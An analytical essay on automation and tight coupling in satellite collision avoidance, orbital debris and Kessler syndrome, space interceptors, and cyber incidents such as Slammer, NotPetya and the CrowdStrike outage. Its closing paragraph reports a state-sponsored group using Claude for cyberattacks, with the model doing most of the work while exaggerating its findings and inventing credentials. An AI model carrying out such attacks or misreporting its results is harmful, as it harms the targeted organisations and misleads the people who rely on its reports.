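Storms are rare, but satellites manoeuvre without notice every day. In October, WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reported SpaceX's count of about 164,000 close approaches in six months, or about 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Most were presumably not dangerous, since the report gives no distance for a "close approach", but in each case the forecast had recently become unreliable. Starlink met about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared ephemerides.

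SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another operator's satellite. Until five hours beforehand, the two were predicted to pass about 9,000 metres apart. The other satellite then manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change with cameras on its own satellites, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour.

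The table shows how much such a surprise matters by comparing the intervention window for the Aeolus encounter, counted from Thursday evening, with the window after a manoeuvre five hours before closest approach. The assumptions are an average wait of four hours for the squadron's next screening, up to an hour and a half for contact with the satellite, and a burn 48 minutes before the encounter. For SpaceX's system, they are half an hour to detect the change and almost no message delay.

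| | Warning days ahead | Surprise, eight-hourly screening | Surprise, SpaceX's system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to effect | 87 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| Time to notice | 4 h | 4 h | 0.5 h |
| Message delay | 1.5 h | 1.5 h | about 0 |
| Time for a command to act | 0.8 h | 0.8 h | 0.8 h |
| **Window** | **about 81 h** | **−1.3 h** | **3.7 h** |

The satellites travel equally fast in all three cases. In the middle column, the wait for information removes the window, much as it does under water. SpaceX's cameras and faster screening restore most of it. According to the *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, SpaceX offers the screening free to other operators and usually returns results in less than a minute.

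SpaceX argues that the 2025 encounter might have ended differently if the response had needed human approval. The timing doesn't really support this, because an operator on call would probably have had more than three hours, but the argument is stronger for shorter warnings. If the warning times in SpaceX's count were spread evenly over the four hours, about a third of the encounters would come too soon for the burn assumed here, whether a person or the software decided. A half-hour wait for human approval would make it too late for another eighth. Wccftech reports that Starlink satellites can also flatten their solar panels to present a smaller target, a last resort that takes less time than a burn. SpaceX says this cuts the risk by a factor of four to ten.

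### Who may decide to move

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects to letting a probability alone trigger a maneuver. Maneuvering uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and may surprise another operator, whose response can create further close approaches. Two encounters with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves old data or a spacecraft with people on board. A company that sets a threshold in software has in effect decided all these cases in advance, perhaps without realizing it.

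Oktenli would let satellites make small, reversible corrections within agreed limits. Larger manoeuvres, or encounters where the other side's intentions are unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or new approval from a person. As data become older or less certain, the satellite should have less authority to act, and should only gather more observations or take the safest response already authorised.

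He does not want a person to approve every manoeuvre, and thinks such a rule could itself be dangerous at this scale, mainly because reviewers would probably soon stop examining requests closely. At five minutes each, Starlink's roughly 1,140 manoeuvres a day would take 95 hours to review. Four people on duty around the clock could just about handle that, so the cost of staff is a lesser concern, but each reviewer would approve almost a hundred manoeuvres in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them against tiny risks. A storm could also bring thousands of requests at once.

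SpaceX's practice is in tension with Oktenli's rule. In the probability table, the satellite with five kilometres of uncertainty would move under SpaceX's threshold but not under the common one, so uncertain data can lead Starlink to act more often. SpaceX would reply that moving early is the cautious choice when the other satellite might be anywhere nearby.

The disagreement is hard to settle because a satellite cannot stop to avoid a collision. The nearest equivalent is to follow its published path, but if another object is in the way, this is safe only if that object's operator knows the path and can move. Oktenli's rule seems right for manoeuvres that could surprise another active satellite. It is less convincing for a small burn to avoid debris, which will not respond, although even that burn changes the forecast for other operators.

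### Sharing forecasts

The US Commerce Department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) is meant to give civil and private operators better collision warnings. It combines the military catalogue with operators' own predicted satellite positions, predicts close approaches and sends users free warning messages, but does not order anyone to move. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* traces the system to Space Policy Directive 3, which President Trump signed in 2018.

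TraCSS had 35 pilot users with about 10,696 satellites in April 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation May 2026* (2026). By August, Oktenli reports, it had 70 users with more than 11,345 satellites. The number of users doubled, but the number of satellites rose by only 6%, because Starlink already made up most of the total. The new users may still have a disproportionate effect, since a single satellite can cause many manoeuvres. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in six months, about ten a day.

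Borowitz (2026) presented a user map in June that shows 21 countries and regions, but not China or Russia. SpaceX says operators from both countries often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) notes that some American, European and Japanese operators don't share forecasts either. The Chinese company SpaceSail plans more than 10,000 satellites, which could lead to the encounters between two large fleets that Hejduk and colleagues worried about.

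In October 2025, NASA and China cooperated to avoid a satellite collision for the first time. China contacted NASA, proposed that NASA's satellite stay on its path and offered to move its own. SpaceX and NASA divide the work the same way. This arrangement requires very little trust because each side reveals only one path, but such direct contact would be too slow for hundreds of encounters a day.

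Military operators have another reason for secrecy, since an enemy could use a forecast to decide where to look or aim. Five of the ten objects that caused the most Starlink manoeuvres were Chinese. One was Yaogan-36 04C, which belongs to a series that Western analysts generally regard as military reconnaissance satellites. It was probably crossing busy orbits, and nothing suggests that it was harassing Starlink, but Starlink could not have known its operator's plans.

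### Satellites that come close on purpose

Some military satellites stay in orbit for years and approach others deliberately. The United States has operated inspection satellites near geostationary orbit since 2014. In 2015 a Russian satellite, Luch, spent months between two commercial Intelsat satellites there. In October 2026, *Russian Satellite Maneuvered Within 'Extreme Proximity' of Iceye Satellite, LeoLabs Reports* (Jewett, 2026) described a similar approach in low orbit. The tracking company LeoLabs said a Russian satellite had deliberately moved very close to one from Iceye, a Finnish company that takes radar images of the ground.

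Inspector satellites often approach their targets slowly. An inspector first matches its target's orbit and may then close in at a metre a second or less, whereas two satellites on crossing paths can meet at more than 10 kilometres a second. At one metre a second, the inspector needs nearly three hours to cover ten kilometres and about 17 minutes to cover the last kilometre. Governments usually have days to notice an approach and ask about it.

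They may still be unable to tell what it means, because a satellite photographing its neighbour, listening to its signals or preparing to damage it can follow much the same path until late in the approach. No treaty sets a minimum distance between satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states should consult before activities that could cause harmful interference, but the owner of an inspection satellite can deny planning any such activity.

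Automatic avoidance helps little here because the probability formula assumes a single fast pass, whereas an inspector may stay alongside for weeks. A satellite that always dodged would also be easy to manipulate, because a rival could approach it repeatedly and make it waste fuel or leave its position. Jamming exploits a similar weakness in a robot that stops when it loses contact. Oktenli's rule is most persuasive in these cases, because the operator usually has time to decide and the software has no good way to judge intent.

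### Interceptors in orbit

Space-based interceptors would leave far less time. These are rockets in low orbit that would hit a ballistic missile while its engines were still burning. In January 2025 President Trump ordered their development as part of the missile defence plan now called Golden Dome.

A long-range solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. If sensors need 50 seconds to detect it and estimate its course, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, 30 seconds are left to decide. If the nearest interceptor is a few hundred kilometres further away, no time is left. A better communications link would not change this, since almost none of the delay comes from sending messages.

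An interceptor that waits could let a nuclear missile through, while one that fires by mistake could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew. NORAD's staff took almost three minutes to reject the false alarm from the faulty chip, and an interceptor would have had to fire before they finished. Governments could reduce the risk of firing by mistake by announcing space launches in advance, but the interceptor's software would still have to classify any unannounced launch. People could set the rules and decide when to switch the system on, but for many launches they couldn't usefully contribute to the decision to fire.

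## Orbital debris: coupling that cannot be undone

Operators can correct a bad manoeuvre with another burn, but they cannot retrieve the fragments from a collision. These fragments cross the paths of other satellites within minutes, and over decades they may break up enough satellites to create new fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them.

Tight coupling usually means both that a failure spreads quickly and that people can do little about it, but either can occur without the other. A mistaken bank transfer may go through in seconds, yet the bank can often reverse it the next day. A debris cloud 850 kilometres up may take decades to do most of its harm, and nobody has a practical way to clear it. In the window formula, the debris has a long time to effect, but a command also takes a long time to act, because a ban on new launches removes none of the fragments already in orbit. If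 those fragments stay up for a century, the window is negative even for harm that is 50 years away.

### How fragments spread and how long they stay

The pieces of a broken satellite leave at slightly different speeds. A fragment that gains speed moves into a higher orbit and takes longer to go round. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, an extra 10 metres a second adds about 23 seconds to a 96-minute orbit, so the fragment falls a full lap behind after 17 days. With an extra 100 metres a second, it does so in less than two days. The cloud therefore stretches into a ring within days or weeks. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of each fragment's orbit. The rate depends on the orbit's altitude and tilt, so over months or years the ring widens into a shell around the planet.

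Fragments have no engines or radios, so satellites can avoid them only if someone knows where they are. Cataloguing half of the debris from a collision typically takes about 100 days, according to the CRASH Clock researchers in the technology magazine Stuff. Avoidance software has no predicted path for a fragment until it is catalogued. Engineers are studying nets, harpoons and robotic arms for removing debris, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to high costs and unsettled liability. Any device that can capture a dead satellite could also be used to capture a rival's working satellite.

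Air resistance clears most fragments from low orbit, and the air thins quickly with height. Four breakups show how much this matters.

| Breakup | Altitude | Catalogued fragments | Still in orbit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US test on the P-78 satellite, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | none after about 15 years |
| Chinese test on Fengyun-1C, 2007 | 860 km | 3,536 | nearly 2,500 in April 2025 |
| Iridium–Cosmos collision, 2009 | 780 km | 2,375 | about 780 in April 2026 |
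| Russian test on Cosmos 1408, 2021 | 485 km | more than 1,500 | few by 2024 |

Lewis and Kessler's *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* gives the altitudes and most of the fragment counts, and CSET reports how long the Chinese and Russian debris stayed in orbit. The count of 780 fragments covers all accidental collisions, but nearly all of them presumably come from this collision. About 70% of the Chinese fragments were still in orbit after 18 years, whereas most of the Russian ones came down within three.

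The 2009 collision was the first between two intact satellites. Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one, collided over Siberia at about 11.5 kilometres a second. Together with the Chinese test, it more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). But NASA attributes most breakups, 214 of the 282 recorded up to the end of 2024, to accidental explosions.

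Overall, debris from anti-satellite tests is clearing slowly. The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counted 2,920 pieces still in orbit, and the 2026 edition counted 2,773, a fall of 5% in a year. The sun was recently near its peak activity, which increases drag, so the decline may well slow.

### The collision rate

Picture one satellite flying through a region with n other satellites in each cubic kilometre. Suppose a collision happens whenever another satellite's centre passes through a target area A around the first. With a relative speed of v, the satellite sweeps out a volume of A × v each second and meets n × A × v others. A region of volume V holds n × V satellites. Multiplying these two numbers counts every collision twice, once for each satellite involved, so the rate for the whole region is half the product:

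> collisions per second = ½ × n² × A × v × V

For collisions between satellites and debris, the two densities replace n², and the half disappears because no pair counts twice.

Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, apply this to Starlink's main shell as it was in June 2025. Satellites in circular orbits with random directions meet at four-thirds of their orbital speed on average, or about 10 kilometres a second at this height. The shell is about 30 kilometres thick and has two satellites in every ten million cubic kilometres. With a target area of 300 square metres, a satellite that could not manoeuvre would collide about once in 53 years. The shell holds some 3,600 satellites, so if none could manoeuvre, the first collision would come after 11 days on average.

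Doubling the number of satellites in a shell quadruples the collision rate, because twice as many satellites each meet twice as many others. An operator who calculates only the risk to a single new satellite will miss half of this effect.

### The CRASH Clock

The CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) extends this calculation to all of low Earth orbit. Thiele and colleagues take the catalogued orbits of satellites, rocket bodies and debris from Space-Track.org and divide low orbit into shells one kilometre thick. An object on an elongated orbit counts in each shell in proportion to the time it spends there. They add up the collision rates for every combination of objects. The clock is one divided by the total, which gives the expected time to a catastrophic collision if all manoeuvres stopped and operators could not control which way their satellites faced.

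If collisions happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within time t is 1 − e^(−t ÷ clock), where the clock is the average time between collisions.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours | Chance within a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% | 4% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% | 72% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% | 94% |

These chances are for low orbit as a whole. *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days*, in Scientific American, applied the 17% to the average satellite, but a single satellite's chance in the Starlink example would be about 1 in 19,000 a day.

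Copies of the paper's first version still circulate and give 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025. The revised equation halves the rate for pairs of the same kind, which probably explains most of the change in these values. Nearly all the risk in 2025 came from pairs of satellites, so that year's value almost doubled, while the 2018 value changed less because pairs of satellites and debris, which need no halving, mattered more then. On a like-for-like basis, the clock fell by more than half in the ten months after June 2025, but comparing the old 2.8 days with the new 2.5 hides this.

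The target areas are the most debatable input. Thiele and colleagues count a collision whenever two satellites or rocket bodies pass within 10 metres of each other, or a satellite and a piece of debris pass within 5 metres, though many such passes would miss. They chose these generous distances because a recent Starlink satellite is about 29 metres long with its solar panels out, and a tumbling one could hit things well away from its centre. With distances about half as large, the clock is 23 days for June 2025 and 701 days for 2018. The choice changes the clock's value fourfold, but with either set of distances the clock falls to about a thirtieth of its 2018 value. That supports the view of Aaron Rosengren, an aerospace engineer who told Scientific American that the trend matters more than the exact number.

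Another assumption is that satellites are scattered at random within each shell. Operators space them carefully, so a fleet might take some time to drift into danger. Thiele and colleagues tested this by simulating the real orbits, and the numbers of passes within one kilometre and within 100 metres were within a factor of two of the formula's results. In the simulation of June 2025, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of each other in the first three hours.

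Under the formula, the risk of a collision is the same in the first hour as in the fiftieth, although the word "clock" suggests a countdown. If engineers took 12 hours to restore control in May 2026, the chance of a collision in the meantime would have been 18%. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* also notes that the calculation leaves out objects too small to track, so the true time to a collision would be shorter.

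Writing in Stuff, the researchers suggest that an exceptionally strong solar storm, a bad software update or a cyberattack could cause such a shutdown. It seems unlikely that any of these would disable every operator at once, but a common-mode failure inside one company would create nearly all of the risk. If manoeuvres had stopped in June 2025, the expected time to a collision involving a Starlink satellite would have been about six days, compared with 5.5 days across all objects.

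### Kessler syndrome

The CRASH Clock does not indicate whether one collision would lead to others. That depends on whether the fragments destroy more satellites before the atmosphere removes them. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described the danger in 1978, and growth of this kind now carries Kessler's name. In simplified form, it becomes a runaway if:

> N × S × A × v × T > 1

The fragments of one breakup cause an average of NSAvT further breakups, a number much like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. N is the number of those fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite, and S is the density of intact satellites and rocket bodies in the region. A is the target area for a collision between a fragment and an intact object, v is their relative speed, and T is the time the fragments stay in the region.

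Lewis and Kessler estimate N at 112, the median of six collisions and tests in which it ranged from 25 to 145. At 10 kilometres a second, a fragment can destroy a satellite about 1,250 times its mass, so a 0.6-kilogram fragment can destroy a 750-kilogram satellite. With their target area of 18 square metres and speed of 7.5 kilometres a second, a region as dense as Starlink's main shell would pass the threshold if fragments stayed for more than about ten years, and a region a tenth as dense would pass it if they stayed for a century. Drag protects low altitudes only while crowding is moderate.

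Kessler and Anz-Meador's *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, published in 2001, applied this kind of test to the catalogue of February 1999. Below 1,020 kilometres, it found possible runaway conditions only between 800 and 970 kilometres. Lewis and Kessler repeated the analysis for March 2025:

| Altitude | Result for March 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 420–520 km | above the unstable threshold: debris grows, then levels off |
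| 520–620 km | at or above the runaway threshold |
| 620–1,000 km | well above the runaway threshold |

The number of satellites changed between the two studies, but the thresholds hardly did. "Runaway" here means that the debris would grow without limit over an infinite time if operators kept replacing their satellites, so a region can be above the threshold for decades without anyone noticing much difference.

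Lewis and Kessler assumed that satellites never manoeuvre to avoid collisions, because they thought the benefit too uncertain to include. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) now considers their result probably too pessimistic. He assumes instead that manoeuvres prevent 99% of breakups, and assesses 16 planned or existing fleets as if each were alone in an empty orbit. Six of them, including SpaceX's planned million orbital data centres, may still exceed their runaway limit, some only if their satellites are larger or less manoeuvrable than he first assumed. Three others exceed only the unstable threshold.

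A fleet's size is a poor guide to whether it exceeds these thresholds. Eutelsat's next fleet, with 528 satellites, is over its unstable threshold, while a planned Starlink fleet of 15,000 is under both its unstable and runaway thresholds. Altitude probably explains much of this difference, since Eutelsat's existing OneWeb satellites fly at about 1,200 kilometres. At 1,800 kilometres, where Blue Origin plans to put part of a fleet, the calculated runaway threshold is less than one satellite.

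Lewis assumes that manoeuvres prevent 99% of breakups. If so, breakups become a hundred times as frequent when manoeuvres stop working, and an outage of less than four days a year would double the annual number. Lewis also found that E-Space's planned swarm of about 454,000 very small satellites would stay below both thresholds if the satellites can manoeuvre, but would exceed the runaway limit above 360 kilometres if they cannot. Long-term stability in such orbits therefore depends on avoidance software working almost without a break for as long as the fleets exist.

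Thiele and colleagues think a cascade would take decades to centuries to develop, which makes it awkward as the only basis for policy. They compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill rather than to a film in which all satellites soon stop working. Operators would carry on, with more warnings, more manoeuvres and a higher risk of damage. For the first months, many of the new fragments would also be missing from the catalogue. Because few wars last for decades, this early period is probably more important to a military planner than the cascade.

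### Debris in war

The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests. None has used such a weapon on another country's satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* calls the effects of these tests "permanent and indiscriminate". The effects are indiscriminate because fragments hit the attacker's satellites and those of neutral countries as readily as the enemy's. But "permanent" is too strong for low altitudes, where the Russian debris decayed rapidly.

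An attacker who depends on satellites therefore has a reason to hold back, which strategists call self-deterrence. The Secure World Foundation finds that only non-destructive weapons, such as jammers, have been used against space systems in current wars. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because jamming is also cheaper and easier to deny, and the attacker can switch it off. Armed forces might prefer it even if debris did not worry them.

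Debris would also be a slow weapon. Suppose a strike left 1,500 trackable fragments spread evenly between 400 and 600 kilometres, among 10,000 satellites that did not try to avoid them. The collision formula gives about three collisions a year using the CRASH Clock's target area, and fewer than one using Lewis and Kessler's. Smaller fragments would add to the damage, and the danger would be higher near the original orbit in the first weeks, but an attacker would still need another way to disable a large fleet during a short war.

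That slowness weakens self-deterrence, because most of the harm comes after the war and mainly affects whoever has the most satellites. A government with few satellites, or one that expects to lose power if it loses the war, may not care much about the state of low orbit in 20 years, yet it could do lasting damage with a single shot at an altitude of 850 kilometres.

In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the Earth, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from them. Nine states, including China and Russia, voted against the resolution, and nine, including India, abstained. Supporters of a binding ban raised it again at UN talks in July, while others objected that a ban on tests would leave states free to develop, deploy and use the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists replies that states would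 lose little from a test ban, because satellites follow predictable paths and missile defence exercises already show whether an interceptor works.

The American pledge also leaves out weapons that are already in orbit. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of such weapons in five years between 2017 and 2025. Several countries are interested in "bodyguard" satellites to protect valuable ones. If such a satellite were armed and allowed to use its weapon without human approval, a decision made by software in seconds could leave debris in orbit for decades.

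### Perrow's tests and a slow cascade

A debris cascade meets most of Perrow's practical tests for tight coupling, even though it unfolds slowly. It continues whether or not anyone attends to it, and nobody can change the order of its steps. People cannot improvise a remedy, because no existing equipment could collect thousands of fragments. The other two tests, slack and alternative routes, are less clear, because operators could move to lower altitudes, where drag clears fragments sooner, and optical fibre could replace some of what satellites do.

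Decades of warning provide a great deal of slack for preventing a region from crossing the threshold. Regulators can refuse licences, and companies can keep satellites under control until they re-enter, which in Lewis's model consistently raises the number of satellites an orbit can hold. Once the fragments are there, extra years of warning help little without a way to remove them.

The cascade is not especially complex in Perrow's sense. Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted it three decades before two intact satellites first collided, and a short formula describes it fairly well. On its own it resembles a dam, which Perrow classed as tightly coupled but linear. The complexity lies in the automated traffic that could set it off. At the May 2026 clock value, a bad update that stopped all manoeuvres for an hour would have had about a 1.7% chance of causing a collision, which engineers could not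 undo even though they could reverse the update.

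## Cyber operations: failure at machine speed through shared software

Computer networks on the ground receive updates throughout the day, and attackers can release programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Faults can therefore spread faster here than in any other domain. Most of what breaks is software, so people can repair much of the damage by reinstalling it.

Networks are complex in Perrow's sense mainly because so many organisations share the same software. A hospital and a shipping company that have never dealt with each other may run the same operating system, database and security program, so one flaw can cause a common-mode failure in both. Both also rely on outside suppliers and forgotten servers that nobody has fully listed. Operators monitor these networks through logs and alerts from the same computers that may be failing or under an intruder's control.

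The coupling is tight because a program can cross the world in a fraction of a second and start running on arrival. But networks are more loosely coupled by some of Perrow's other criteria. Many organisations keep backups, spare machines or paper forms, so how tightly shared software couples them depends partly on how well they have prepared for a fault in it.

### Slammer and the ten-minute outbreak

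Slammer was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without anyone's help. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, among computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds.

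The real outbreak took longer because the worm's copies soon clogged the connections they were using. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and think the true number was higher.

If someone had noticed the Slammer worm in its first moments and taken one minute to decide what to do, the outbreak would have grown about 130-fold in that minute. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, a fast response for a Saturday. But the worm took effect in ten minutes and the sites took up to an hour to notice and act, so their intervention window was about minus 50 minutes. The blocking relieved congested networks but did not limit the number of infected machines.

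An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes in July 2001. At that pace, a worm grows from one machine to 75,000 in about ten hours, which gives administrators time to hear about it and protect some of their computers. Both worms exploited widely used software, so the difference in how well people could respond was mostly due to speed.

Slammer's traffic alone led airlines to cancel flights, put some of Bank of America's cash machines out of service and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Few people running those services could have predicted that a flaw in database software would affect them this way, which makes the disruption a good example of interactive complexity.

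A researcher discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a fix before the public learned of it. Owners had about six months to install the fix before the harm began but, as with orbital debris, almost no time to contain the harm afterward.

### NotPetya and the limits of aim

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya began disabling computers in Ukraine and then around the world. In 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military, called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. A US grand jury later indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but the charges have not been proven in court.

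The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that three of the victims together lost nearly $1 billion: the delivery company TNT Express, a large American drug maker and Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week, or its administrative systems for almost a month. According to the department's indictment, about 80 of Heritage Valley's medical facilities were affected.

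The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million to NotPetya, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The article also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably counts infected computers, not money, because Maersk and the three victims in the indictment lost about $1.3 billion in total. If those losses were part of the remaining 20%, Ukraine would have lost more than $5 billion, over 4% of its output that year.

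*Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (New York Fed, 2021) reports that the NotPetya attack spread beyond its original target inadvertently. If so, its makers lost control of it when they released it. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities, but even if it didn't, its geographic limits would be hard to apply to a program like NotPetya because many companies' internal networks cross borders.

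NotPetya also harmed companies whose computers it did not affect. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that disruption spread from the firms it hit to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. This suggests that a planner who counts only infected machines will miss most of the financial damage. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, which is Perrow's test of substitution applied to an economy.

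Maersk's chairman said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as ITPro reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. No one could clear a debris cloud 850 kilometres up that quickly. But rebuilding computers reverses only part of the harm, because it can't help a patient whose operation came too late.

### The CrowdStrike update

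CrowdStrike, an American company, makes security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the program runs in the core of the operating system and loads early when the computer starts, so it can catch hostile programs that also start early. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing new attack techniques to look for. Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

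The file had affected about 8.5 million devices by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effects were disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included large organisations that run essential services.

No single fault was enough to cause the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how several combined:

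- One part of the program expected 21 pieces of input, while another supplied only 20.
- The tests had let the 21st accept any value, so the program never tried to read it.
- The software that checked new files also assumed there would be 21.
- Nothing stopped the program from reading past the end of its list.

The mismatch had been on customers' computers since February. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, which the company cites as one reason it trusted the new one. On 19 July, one of two additions used the 21st input for the first time.

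This looks like a normal accident, in which several small faults did no harm until they combined. But CrowdStrike already had the missing safeguards for its main program, which it released in stages and let customers keep one or two versions behind. It did neither for these smaller files because they were meant to reach customers quickly. By Perrow's later standard, the mismatch was a genuine surprise, but sending the file to everyone at once was a choice to operate without slack.

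The window formula shows why withdrawing the file quickly helped only some computers. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to notice the fault, decide what to do and act. The table compares those 78 minutes with the time to effect for computers that connected at different times, assuming each loaded the file and crashed within a minute.

| Computer connects | Time to effect, from release | CrowdStrike's response | Time to spare |
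| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| immediately | 1 min | 78 min | −77 min |
| 60 minutes after release | 61 min | 78 min | −17 min |
| 90 minutes after release | 91 min | 78 min | 13 min |

Withdrawing the file fully protected the computer in the last row, which never received it, but did not help computers like those in the other two rows. Many of these crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so someone had to repair them by hand.

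On average, about 109,000 computers failed each minute. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, the repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or ten eight-hour days for about 27,000 people. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the fault. That figure includes customers the file never reached, and the share online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it is weak evidence about the last machines to recover.

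Mac and Linux computers did not crash, and neither did Windows machines that were switched off at the time. An organisation with a mixture of systems therefore kept some capacity. However, a mixture requires staff to maintain and secure more kinds of software, each with its own flaws.

### Programs that respond on their own

After Slammer, Moore and colleagues concluded that defence against fast worms had to be automatic because administrators could not react in time. Many organisations now let security software act without human approval, within limits set by the owner. CrowdStrike's program, for example, can be set either to report suspicious activity or to block it. Typical automatic actions differ in how much damage they do when taken in error.

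| Automatic action | Effect of a false alarm | How staff undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine a file | one application stops, or the whole computer if the file is essential | restore the file, if the computer still starts |
| Isolate a computer | every service that relies on it loses access | send a release command, if one channel is still open |
| Disable an account | its owner cannot work, and may be the person who could fix the problem | another administrator restores it |
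| Block one type of traffic | every service that uses that traffic stops | remove the block |

In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to mistake an essential Windows file for a virus. The program quarantined the file on computers running Windows XP, and many then lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. As with the CrowdStrike update, the defensive software itself caused the kind of damage an attacker might have sought.

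Blocking traffic can be just as harmful. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer was an ideal case for filtering, since its traffic was easy to recognise and few essential services used the same channel. They warned that if a worm spread through a channel that websites need, blocking that channel could do more harm than the worm. A program that decides within a second has no time to check which services it will cut off, such as a hospital's access to its records.

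Mistakes are manageable when they happen independently. Suppose security software runs on 100,000 computers and wrongly isolates each one about once in a million hours. Staff would sort out two or three false alarms a day. But if an update makes the software misjudge a file that every computer has, it could isolate all 100,000 within minutes, including the ones staff need to fix the problem.

As a precaution, the owner might let the software isolate up to 50 computers in ten minutes and require a person's approval for more. A bad update could then disable only 50 machines before someone looked. But at Slammer's initial pace, a real outbreak would grow from one computer to 50 in about 48 seconds, and the cap would leave the rest exposed while the software waited for approval. Like the ship that suspects a fault in its missile defence, a network under attack has no state that is safe against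 both errors, which here are isolating computers needlessly and leaving them exposed. The owner has to decide in advance which error would be worse, and the answer probably differs between an office and a power station.

### Adding slack

Staged release adds slack to updates. A company sends a new file to a small group of computers and checks that they still work before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that crashed and then waited, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

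Staged rollouts work best for faults that appear quickly and often. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up in a group of ten Windows computers. If a fault crashes only one machine in 1,000, a company needs a first group of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. A fault that depends on a later change can pass every stage and stay hidden, as the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs did for almost five months.

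Releasing an update in three stages an hour apart also means that the last customers are protected two hours late. That delay would hardly have mattered for the fix that prevented Slammer, which was available for half a year, but it would make a file useless if the file was meant to stop a worm already spreading as fast as Slammer did. Companies therefore have a good reason to treat urgent updates differently, which is how CrowdStrike came to have a release route without stages.

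Reversible actions also loosen coupling. Software can quarantine a file instead of deleting it, or isolate a computer for 30 minutes and then reconnect it unless a person extends the isolation. This time limit resembles the one on an undersea vehicle's permission to attack, except that it ends a defensive action. An intruder might wait out the 30 minutes, so the limit suits suspected intrusions better than confirmed ones.

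The means of reversing a mistake also has to work after the mistake has happened. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, but this didn't help computers that crashed before they could connect. Security software that isolates a machine should leave a channel through which staff can release it, though an attacker may look for that channel.

### AI agents and hurried repairs in late 2026

Both attackers and defenders now use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes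 invented login details that didn't work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those errors are weak evidence that agents will stay unreliable.

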